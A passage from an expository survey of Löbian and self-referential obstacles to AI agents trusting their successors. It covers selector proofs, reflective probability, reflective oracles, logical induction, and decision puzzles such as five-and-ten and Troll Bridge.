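A successor that acts for itself is harder, as Weaver acknowledges. His scheme resembles the earlier attempt in which each generation accepted one "provably" fewer than its parent, except that the count never reaches zero. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the language, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. Agent 1 may perform an act b if it can prove

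b → W^κ₁ G,

where W^κ₁ G is the goal G with κ₁ W's in front of it. Agent 2 uses κ₂ instead, and all the agents reason in the same theory. Weaver assumes that agent 1 can prove that agent 2 will do something if built. For example, agent 2 might have a slow method that is sure to achieve the goal, and be looking for a faster one. Agent 1 then reasons:

1. If I build agent 2, it will perform some act b, and so b → W^κ₂ G will be provable.
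2. Everything provable is assertible, so b → W^κ₂ G is assertible. By capture, b is too.
3. So W^κ₂ G is assertible. This adds one W to the κ₂ already there, which makes κ₁.

Agent 1 has met its criterion and may build agent 2, which can approve agent 3 in the same way.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms about the constants, since a sequence of ordinary numbers can decrease only finitely many times. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He remarks that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions have a "nonstandard flavor", thinks this is probably unavoidable, and admits that his own system is nonstandard too.

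The scheme has a more serious problem. Weaver assumes that versions of both his theorems hold for the enlarged theory: everything it proves is assertible, and it never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. They can't both hold:

1. For every n, the enlarged theory proves that κ₁ is at least n, using the first n axioms about the constants. PA can verify this for all n at once.
2. So for every n, "κ₁ is at least n" is assertible.
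3. By the axiom for "every", "κ₁ is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. The theory refutes this sentence, since κ₁ is not as large as κ₁ + 1. So 0 = 1 is assertible.

Every sentence is then assertible, including G with any number of W's in front of it, and an agent may do anything. The theory of the constants is ω-inconsistent, because it proves that κ₁ is some number but also proves that κ₁ is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. The axiom for "every" turns this into an assertible contradiction. Parametric polymorphism avoids the problem because its theory can't prove that its κ is greater than 0.

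Weaver's rule therefore works for a machine that decides whether to act on its own proofs or an assistant's, but his scheme for successors fails as it stands.

### Giving up multiplication

The computer scientist Dan Willard developed theories that prove their own consistency in the ordinary sense. Each has a self-referential axiom stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Willard's theories avoid this because they prove less arithmetic than PA does.

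The tradeoff is that these theories can't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. They can calculate that 3 × 4 = 12, but they can't prove that every number has a square.

This matters because of the size of code numbers. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, while squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. Joining a text to a copy of itself also doubles its length, and the proof of the incompleteness theorem relies on many such operations on formulas and proofs. A theory can't carry out the proof if it can't prove that the resulting codes exist.

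The known exceptions to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem are narrow. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, recalls that two of his exceptions fail if we add the axiom that multiplication is total. Those two theories also prove their own consistency only for proofs by semantic tableaux, which don't use modus ponens and so can't build on lemmas. To cover ordinary proofs, his theories must also give up the totality of addition.

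An agent that used such a theory would lose a lot of proving power. It couldn't prove, for example, that a program that takes n² steps on an input of size n always finishes. It would also gain less from a proof of consistency than Fallenstein's agents do. Those agents rely on the fact that a calculation would expose a false theorem of the right form, but a theory that can't prove that large numbers exist may be unable to prove that there is a number encoding this calculation.

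### One proof for each possible contradiction

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA and changes what counts as proving consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he surveys this approach and argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI.

Artemov accepts that PA can't prove Con(PA), but he denies that this sentence expresses consistency. Con(PA) begins with "for every x", and in a nonstandard model x also ranges over the extra elements, which code no actual proofs. Artemov thinks the mathematician David Hilbert understood consistency as a claim about actual proofs only. He therefore represents it as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

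Artemov requires a PA proof of a series of statements to have two parts, which together he calls a selector proof. The first is a program, the selector, that takes any number n and produces a PA proof of the nth statement. The second is a single PA proof that the program succeeds for every n. Artemov points out that mathematicians already work this way. Textbooks derive the principle of complete induction (if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers do, then every number has it) by giving a recipe that works for any property, and PA can't state the principle for all properties in one sentence.

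His selector for consistency relies on the fact that arithmetic can define truth for all sentences up to any fixed limit on quantifier complexity. Given a proof d in PA, it writes out the following argument:

1. The proof d contains finitely many formulas, so some limit covers them all. Take the definition of truth for that limit.
2. The axioms in d are true by this definition, and the rules of inference preserve truth. So every line of d is true.
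3. 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, so d is not a proof of 0 = 1.

PA can carry out this argument for each d, and it can prove that the selector always succeeds. By Tarski's theorem, no single definition of truth works for every d, so the arguments don't combine into a proof of Con(PA).

For the same reason, the selector's proofs must use more and more of PA's axioms. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that if finitely many axioms were enough for all the proofs, PA could prove the general statement, because PA proves the soundness of each finite part of itself. So a parent that reasons in PA can trust a successor that uses only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms. But this repeats the descending hierarchy, since the successor is weaker and can't approve a copy of itself.

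*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to set theory. The selector lists the axioms that d uses, and ZF proves that these finitely many axioms are consistent.

### The case against Artemov's reading

A much simpler selector does the same job. It turns Feferman's argument, which Weaver used against reflective coherence, into a program. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the program writes out the check of that fact as a PA proof. If n does code one, the program derives the nth statement from the contradiction. PA can verify that the program always produces a proof of the nth statement.

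Artemov rejects the simpler selector as "gerrymandered". He requires a selector to reflect a genuine argument that d contains no contradiction, as his own does. He grants that this is an informal judgement but replies that his opponents make one too. PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof, but they dismiss this result because they judge that the Rosser formula does not express consistency.

The reply is fair, but the formal result remains weak. Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof that a theory T is consistent exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then T is consistent". If T is PA, this condition holds trivially, though Gadsby notes that the selectors from this general result may not meet Artemov's informal requirement. If T is PA with the added axiom Con(PA), no selector proof exists, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out to Artemov in 2019.

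Other logicians had objected as soon as Artemov released the first version of his argument in 2019. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, posted to FOM, a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) wrote that he had not worked through the details but thought results of this kind had long been known. He compared the argument to an earlier attempt by the philosopher Michael Detlefsen that had not convinced him. Another FOM post, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, calls the statement "for every n, it is provable that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" "a very weak notion", comparable to consistency in Rosser's sense. In a later post under the same title, Heck (2019) quotes Artemov's reply that this was a misunderstanding, since his paper had described that statement as worse than his real proposal.

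The real proposal adds an explicit selector, a program we can run and whose output we can check. Without it, the bare statement guarantees actual proofs only if PA is 1-consistent, because PA might prove that a proof exists when none does, as PA* does. But for consistency we didn't need the program, because checking n directly already settles the nth statement.

Heck (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, questions the claim that Con(PA) is too strong and asks what it could mean to understand the sentence other than by its standard interpretation. On that interpretation, its variable x ranges only over the ordinary numbers, and Con(PA) is true exactly if PA has no proof of 0 = 1. Nonstandard models explain why PA can't prove the sentence, but they don't change what it means. If they did, "every number is even or odd" would also be too strong, since its "every" ranges over the same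 extra elements in those models.

### Does it give an agent what it needs?

An agent that wants to approve a successor needs the soundness schema, and selector proofs seem at first to supply it. For any particular number n and sentence φ, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, PA can prove φ by the same steps, and if it doesn't, PA can show that by calculation. Gadsby, who traces the observation to Gödel, notes that PA can verify that this works for every n and φ. In Artemov's sense, then, PA proves its own soundness as well as its consistency.

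But suppose a parent uses this result to judge a successor that acts only on proofs in PA:

1. If the successor performs act b, some number n codes a proof of b → G.
2. By the selector proof, PA proves "if n codes a proof of b → G, then b → G".
3. PA also proves that n codes such a proof, by calculation.
4. So PA proves b → G.

The parent already knows from the successor's code that the successor acts only when PA proves b → G. But the parent needs b → G itself. To get it, the parent would have to prove the single statement "for every n, if n codes a proof of b → G, then b → G", which is equivalent to □(b → G) → (b → G). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves b → G. PA can prove the statement for each particular n, but that isn't enough, because the parent doesn't know in advance which n the successor will find.

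The selector proof of consistency doesn't give the parent even the limited trust that Fallenstein's agents have. To be sure that the successor never proves a false claim of the form "at every time, a certain checkable condition holds", the parent must know that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1. It knows only that for every n, PA *proves* that n doesn't code such a proof. This would also be true if PA were inconsistent, as the simpler selector shows. Grobner states that selector proofs yield neither the soundness schema nor Con(T).

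Selector proofs could still serve as licences to act. Gadsby lists the statement that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 among those with a selector proof in PA. A machine allowed to act on selector proofs could therefore build Weaver's ship without any new predicate, and if PA is sound, it would never act on a false statement. The permission would again come from the machine's designers.

Artemov goes further. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) claims that selector proofs eliminate "reflection towers", in which each theory needs a stronger one to justify it. The 2026 survey concludes that the remaining work for safe AI is engineering, alignment and formal verification. He is right that a system reasoning in PA can certify any given derivation, but a program that checks proofs line by line could always do that. The Löbian obstacle concerns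 proofs that a successor has not yet found, and the agent at T₇ still needs its tower for those.

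## Do probabilities avoid the paradoxes?

Thomason's theorem concerned Ann, who believed that all her beliefs were true and ended up believing everything. Ann could only believe a sentence or not believe it. Suppose she instead has a degree of belief in every sentence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). She can then give a liar-like sentence a number in between, which might let her describe her own beliefs without contradiction.

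In a 2013 draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probabilities very nearly avoid the paradoxes. Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Although a language can't contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol for a reasoner's own probabilities. The draft presents this as an improvement on languages like Kripke's, in which many harmless sentences lack a truth value along with the paradoxical ones, and no predicate can pick out the sentences that lack one.

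Let P(φ) be Ann's probability for φ. The draft requires P to be coherent, meaning that Ann could have obtained it by distributing a total weight of 1 over possible models and setting P(φ) to the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Logical truths then get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a forum post, explains why numbers that obey these rules always come from such a weighting. Go through all the sentences in order. Whenever the choices so far leave a sentence open, toss a biased coin to decide whether to add it or its negation, using Ann's probability for it given those choices. The result is a complete and consistent theory, and it contains φ with probability P(φ). (Commenters on the post pointed out that we also have to assume that equivalent sentences get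 the same number.)

### "My probability for this is below 1"

We now add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention Ann's probabilities. P(φ) is the number itself, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression for it inside a sentence. Ideally, Ann would be certain of every true bound on her own probabilities, and only of true ones. For all fractions a and b, this would mean

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

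No coherent P satisfies this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which in words is "my probability for this sentence is below 1".

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Then Ann is certain that it is below 1. That is what G states, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) = 1. Then Ann is certain of G, and so certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. Since she is certain only of true bounds, P(G) is below 1, which is again a contradiction.

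The draft keeps only one direction, which it calls the reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Ann is still certain of every true bound with strict inequalities, but she may also be certain of some false ones. Step 1 still works, so P(G) = 1. Step 2 fails because Ann can now be wrongly certain that her probability for G is below 1. By the reflection principle, she is also certain that it is above 0.9, 0.99, and every other fraction less than 1. She therefore thinks it falls short of 1 by an infinitely small amount.

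With 0.5 in place of 1, G becomes "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, Ann would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, she would be certain of that and therefore that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. By the reflection principle, Ann is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or between any closer bounds around 0.5, but she is not certain whether it is below 0.5. She gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, which is consistent with P(G) = 0.5. If she knew the exact value, she would know that G is false.

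The draft concludes that Tarski's theorem depends, in a sense, on demanding infinite precision. But allowing an infinitely small error brings back ω-inconsistency, the defect found in the theorems of FS. If T is ZFC, for example, Ann is certain that there is some n for which P(⌜G⌝) is below 1 − 1/n, since this is true of any number below 1. Yet for each particular n, she is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is *not* below 1 − 1/n.

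### Why such a P exists

The proof shows that some P describes itself correctly. Let A be the set of all coherent probability assignments for the enlarged language that give the theorems of a consistent theory T, such as ZFC, probability 1. Take any member P′ of A and list all the true bounds on its values as sentences about the symbol P. For example, if P′(φ) is 0.3, the list includes "0.2 < P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.4". Let f(P′) be the set of members of A that give every sentence on this list probability 1. This set always has at least one member, because we can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as P′ there.

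If some P belongs to f(P), it gives probability 1 to all the true bounds on its own values, which is the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a "fixed point" exists if A and f meet certain conditions. The main one is that f has a closed graph, which means that if P′₁, P′₂, P′₃ and so on approach P′, and members Pₙ of each f(P′ₙ) approach some P, then P belongs to f(P′).

This step needs the strict inequalities. If P′(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does any value close enough to it. The corresponding sentence is therefore on all the lists from some point on, and P also gives it probability 1. The proof would fail with exact values. For example, 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on approach 0.3, but the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.3" is on none of their lists. The proof shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it.

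Ann's probabilities obey the reflection principle, but she can't be certain that they do. She is certain of G, and hence that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. If she were also certain of the principle, and knew her probabilities to be coherent, she would conclude that she is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1, and therefore certain of G. She would then be certain both that P(⌜G⌝) is 1 and that it is below 1. The draft left open whether a weaker principle could be useful while being both true of P and certain according to P.

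### The button again

Under the reflection principle, a sequence of agents can trust one another enough to put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares report that Fallenstein found the procrastination paradox in this system "in almost the same form as proof-based systems". The short argument below shows how it can arise.

All the agents use the same P. Let E(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n presses the button exactly if P(E(n)) < 1, so it waits only if it is certain that a later agent will press.

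1. Suppose P(E(n)) is below 1 for some n.
2. If some agent after agent n + 1 presses, that agent also comes after agent n. So P(E(n + 1)) is at most P(E(n)), and is also below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜E(n + 1)⌝) is below 1, and therefore to the statement that agent n + 1 presses.
4. But then P(E(n)) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

So P(E(n)) = 1 for every n, and no agent presses. When all the agents used one consistent theory, they all pressed, because the theory could not prove enough about its own proofs to justify waiting. P does not have this limitation, so it assigns probability 1 to a falsehood. Requiring more confidence can't help, because the agents already require certainty.

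### Programs that predict each other

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the players are programs that know each other's code and have unlimited time. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. If both could predict correctly by some other means, the first would choose the same as the second, and the second would choose the opposite of the first, which is impossible.

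Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this with an imaginary device that the programs can consult. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and a fraction p. It asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that are sure to finish and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1, for "yes".
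- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, the oracle answers 0, for "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about M with p = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. If M returned 1 with a probability of 0.7, the oracle would always answer 1, so M would always return 0. If the probability were 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0, so M would always return 1. Only 0.5 is consistent, and the oracle has to answer this query by tossing a fair coin. If M used p = 0.7 instead, it would have to return 1 with a probability of 0.7, so the oracle would answer 1 with a probability of 0.3.

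Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all such programs at once. Like the reflection principle, the rules leave questions open only at exact values. Ann doesn't know which side of the threshold her probability is on, and a program that queries the oracle about its own threshold gets a random answer.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose action 1 is worth 0.9 on average and action 0 is worth 0.5. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (0.9 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.7, and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 0.5. The oracle answers "yes", so the agent takes action 1. The agent doesn't have to work out the two values first, because the program can sample them by simulating the world, including any other agents in it.

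If the actions are equally good, the query falls on the threshold and the agent may choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. So in Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

These agents can also procrastinate. Let Bᵢ be a program that runs agent i and returns 1 if the agent presses the button. If the agent waits, Bᵢ queries the oracle about Bᵢ₊₁ in order to return 1 with the same probability as Bᵢ₊₁. Let bᵢ be the probability that Bᵢ returns 1, which is meant to be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses. Agent i queries the oracle about whether bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and presses if the answer is "yes".

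Suppose some bᵢ were below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁, which is at most bᵢ, would also be below 1, so agent i would certainly press and bᵢ would equal 1, a contradiction. Therefore every bᵢ is 1, and each agent's query falls exactly on the threshold. The oracle may then answer so that all the agents press, or so that none ever does. If none does, each bᵢ is 1 only because bᵢ₊₁ is 1.

### Prediction with an oracle

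Recent work uses reflective oracles mainly for learning and games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses them in a theory of agents that learn in a world containing other agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives players a shared oracle so that they can reason about each other's strategies. No program can replace the oracle, but for some reflective oracles a program can produce better and better approximations to the answer probabilities. We can't tell how close the approximations are at any given time.

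*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies these oracles to predicting a sequence of bits. Solomonoff induction combines the forecasts of a class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For any computable predictor, another program can print whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability, so no computable predictor does well on every computable sequence. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve this, because the best predictor for hypotheses that use the oracle needs a stronger oracle.

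With a reflective oracle, the best predictor, ξ, belongs to the class of hypotheses it predicts. For every hypothesis ν in the class, ξ assigns each finite sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that ν assigns it, where K is the length in bits of ν's shortest description.

Kusum's bound also covers the contrarian program, which asks the oracle which bit ξ gives the higher probability and prints the other one. Each time ξ gives the printed bit a probability below one half, ξ falls behind the contrarian by a factor of more than 2. Since ξ can't fall behind by a factor of more than 2ᴷ in total, this can happen only about K times on average, where K is now the length of the contrarian's description. The rest of the time, ξ must give both bits a probability of exactly one half. That probability is exactly at the threshold in the contrarian's question, so the oracle answers at random and the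 contrarian can no longer reliably contradict ξ's prediction.

Kusum uses the bound to show that ξ can learn a partial pattern, such as "every even bit repeats the one before", even if no computable process generates the odd bits. The comparison hypothesis uses the pattern to predict the even bits and ξ's own forecasts for the odd bits.

### A market in sentences

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A sensible answer would give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. But a coherent reasoner whose theory settles the digit must give probability 1 to the correct one, however long that digit takes to calculate.

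In *Logical Induction* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a method that a computer can carry out, though very slowly. It treats probabilities as market prices. On each day n, the market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share in the sentence φ. The share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory such as PA.

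A trader is an efficient program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit, and the paper gives an algorithm that produces one.

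For example, suppose a series of theorems is easy to generate but hard to prove. If their prices stayed below 0.9 forever, a trader could buy one share in each, wait for the proofs and make at least 0.1 per share. The prices therefore have to approach 1, often long before the theorem prover reaches them.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the method, says that logical inductors trust the underlying theorem prover only in a "finitary" sense. The probability they assign to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than n symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, even if we replace n with a much faster-growing number. But the probability they assign to Con(PA) doesn't approach 1, because PA doesn't prove it.

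For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "today's price of χₙ is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The price of χₙ on day n tends to p as n grows. To see why, let p be 0.8:

- If the price were 0.7 or less on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on all of them. A trader who bought a share on each of those days would make at least 0.3 each time.
- If the price were 0.9 or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on all of them. A trader who sold a share on each of those days would make at least 0.9 each time.

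The same argument works for prices closer to 0.8, so the price must converge to 0.8. A trader who bought at any price below 0.8 and sold at any price from 0.8 up would profit every day. The continuity rule forbids this strategy because the trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8.

### Trust in later prices

The self-trust theorem of *Logical Induction* relates today's prices to those on a later day f(n). Today's probability of φ, given that its later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if today's price of φ is low.

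The precise statement replaces "above 0.95" with a gradual condition. Let w be 0 if the later price is at most p, let it rise steadily to 1 as that price goes from p to p + δ, and let it stay at 1 from there on. If φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, and Eₙ is the average expected on day n, then

Eₙ(φ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

up to an error that tends to 0 as n grows. Here φ may be a different sentence each day, as long as a program can generate the series efficiently.

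The theorem would be false if its condition were sharp. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of φ will be below 0.5". Given that the later price will be exactly 0.5, φ is false, so today's probability of φ should be near 0, not 0.5. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, today's probability is roughly 0.5. Someone who knew the later price exactly could do better than the later market on this sentence, so the theorem allows only limited precision in the condition.

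A logical inductor therefore trusts what its own later prices indicate about whether sentences are true. A parent needs more than this to approve a successor, because the successor will act on its prices, and its actions may affect whether the sentences are true. The parent has to show that letting the successor choose is at least as good as making the choice itself, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Demski and colleagues study that question for agents that maximise expected utility. The successor may also be a different program, and the theorem doesn't cover another program's prices.

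The theorem also describes only long-run behavior. It sets no limit on the error on day 1,000, and a parent may get only one chance to decide whether to build a particular successor.

The trading criterion by itself also doesn't seem to rule out endless delay. Suppose an agent waits whenever the price of "I will press the button later" is at least 0.9, and the price never falls below that. The agent then never presses, so the sentence is false, but no finite calculation can refute it. A trader who sold a share every day could never count the profit, because on any given day the agent might still press later, and then all the shares would pay out.

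### Should degrees of belief be coherent?

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that sentences about one's own degrees of belief can make it irrational to be coherent. One common argument for coherence is that incoherent degrees of belief are needlessly inaccurate. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth value of its sentence, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

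Let B be the sentence "Ann's degree of belief in B is below 0.5". Let x be her degree of belief in B and y her degree of belief in "not B".

- If x is at least 0.5, B is false, and her inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². The lowest possible value is 0.25, for x = 0.5 and y = 1.
- If x is below 0.5, B is true, and her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y². This is always above 0.25, because 1 − x is above 0.5.

The most accurate degrees of belief are therefore 0.5 in B and 1 in "not B". They add up to 1.5, so they are incoherent. The most accurate coherent choice is 0.5 for each, which is twice as inaccurate.

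The argument that incoherent people lose bets doesn't settle the matter, because a bookmaker who knows x can also win against a coherent Ann. If x is at least 0.5, B is false, and the bookmaker sells her a bet on B. If x is below 0.5, "not B" is false, and the bookmaker sells her a bet on "not B".

Catrin Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015 that minimising inaccuracy in this way has other drawbacks, including a loss of introspection. If Ann follows Caie's recommendation, her degree of belief in B is 0.5. But B is provably equivalent to the claim that her degree of belief in B is below 0.5, and this claim is false. If she knew her own degree of belief in B, her degree of belief in the claim would be 0. So either she doesn't know her own degree of belief in B, or she has different degrees of belief in two provably equivalent sentences.

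Even if Ann ignored accuracy, she would have to choose between being coherent and knowing all her own degrees of belief exactly, because no one can do both. If she did both, she would know whether her degree of belief in B is below 0.5. Her degree of belief in B would then have to be 1 or 0, and she would be wrong about B either way. The 2013 draft shows that she can stay coherent if she accepts an infinitely small uncertainty about her own degrees of belief. It doesn't show that this is the most accurate option, and by Caie's measure another option is more accurate.

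Campbell-Moore's own proposal, in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapts Kripke's construction to probabilities. Some sentences get a range of probabilities rather than a single value, and in the extreme case the range runs from 0 to 1. She also uses a truth predicate to restate the principle that people know their own probabilities. Under the original principle, if Ann's probability for φ is at least r, she is certain that it is. The restated principle begins "if it is *true* that Ann's probability for φ is at least r". A paradoxical claim about Ann's probabilities is neither true nor false in Kripke's sense, so the restated principle requires nothing of her.

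Others write axioms for probability directly, as logicians do for truth. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) starts from the conflict in Montague's theorem between two principles about a property, "whatever has this property is true" and "every theorem has this property". For degrees of belief, the first principle looks easier to give up, since people can be certain of something false.

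Caie's conclusion depends on letting Ann consider how her degree of belief will affect the truth of B when she chooses it. If we instead hold the truth of B fixed while comparing degrees of belief, 1 is best when B is true and 0 is best when B is false. But if B is true, moving to 1 makes it false, and then moving to 0 makes it true again, so Ann's degree of belief never settles, as in Gupta and Belnap's revision process.

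## Can a proof about a choice make itself true?

Ann's degree of belief in B affected whether B was true. Similarly, a proof about what an agent will do can affect whether its own conclusion is true if the agent acts on the proof. A proof of Gödel's sentence would make that sentence false, but other sentences become true if an agent finds a proof of them. These sentences are related to Curry's paradox and to Henkin's sentence "This sentence is provable", and Löb's theorem shows that they have proofs. Such a proof can lead an agent to make a foolish choice, but it can also let two agents cooperate when each is waiting for the other.

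### Five dollars or ten

An agent has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note from a table, and it wants as much money as possible. It reasons in a sound theory T that describes both the notes and the agent's own code. The agent first checks whether T proves the sentence

S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

If T proves S, the agent takes the $5, which then looks like the better choice. Otherwise it takes the $10. (We let it check all of T's proofs, which is an idealisation.)

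We would expect S to have no proof, because the $10 note is worth $10. But in classical logic, "if φ, then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. If the agent leaves the $10 on the table, the second half of S is therefore true, whatever amount it mentions. Now reason in T:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
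4. So if S is provable, then S.

By Löb's theorem, T proves S, so the agent takes the $5.

This is the five-and-ten problem. Unlike the theories that made agents put off pressing the button, T has not proved anything false. T also proves "If I take the $10, I get $10". The two results are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10.

S is a version of Henkin's sentence. Since the $10 note is not worth $0, S is true exactly if the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 exactly if S is provable. S is therefore equivalent to its own provability.

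We could have the agent look for proofs about both notes and act on the first complete comparison it finds. The ordinary proof that the $10 note is worth $10 is a few lines long, so this agent would probably find it first and choose correctly. But its choice would then depend on its search order, and in a more complicated world the misleading proof could be shorter.

### Doing what one is proved not to do

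Once T has proved that the agent will not take the $10, T also proves every conditional that begins "If I take the $10". A common remedy is to prevent T from proving that the agent will not take the $10. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether T proves that the agent will not perform some action. If so, the agent performs that action. Researchers sometimes call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

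If T is sound, the agent never has to follow the rule. If T proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and T would have proved something false. So T cannot prove this. It cannot prove S either, because S and the true value of the $10 note together imply that the agent doesn't take it. The agent therefore finds no reason to prefer the $5 and takes the $10.

The rule guarantees that T remains consistent if we add the assumption that the agent performs a given action. But a consistent theory can still be wrong, as PA* is, and the situation it describes may be nothing like the real one.

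### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's example "Troll Bridge" exploits this weakness. An agent that reasons in a theory T must choose whether to cross a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. We assume that T is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

The agent follows the rule from the previous example, so it crosses if T proves that it will not cross. Apart from that, it crosses only if T proves that crossing is worth 10. (It also stays if T proves that it will not stay, but the argument doesn't use this.) Let B be the sentence "If I cross, I get −10", and reason in T:

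1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It does so either because T proves that it will not cross, or because T proves that crossing is worth 10.
3. In the second case, T proves that crossing is worth both 10 and −10. This is impossible, so T again proves that the agent will not cross.
4. So T proves in both cases that the agent will not cross. By D3, T also proves that it has this proof, and by the agent's code the agent then crosses. So T proves that the agent crosses as well, and is inconsistent.
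5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, then B.

By Löb's theorem, T proves B. If T is consistent, it proves neither that the agent will not cross nor that crossing is worth 10, so the agent stays where it is.

The rule works as intended, since T does not prove that the agent will stay. But T proves that if the agent crosses, T is inconsistent. Adding to T the assumption that the agent crosses therefore gives a consistent but unsound theory, much like PA*.

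B is a reasonable prediction in one sense, since anyone who knew the agent's code and saw the agent cross could infer that something had gone wrong with T. But B is a poor guide to action, because crossing the bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. The agent needs to know what *would* happen if it crossed, and "if" in classical logic doesn't express this. There is still no generally accepted account of such conditionals for an agent that can read its own code.

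The troll is contrived, since ordinary bridges don't depend on the consistency of arithmetic. If we gave the agent the extra axiom that T is consistent, it would cross. But if the troll checked this stronger theory instead of T, the same argument would stop the agent again.

### Two agents that wait for each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

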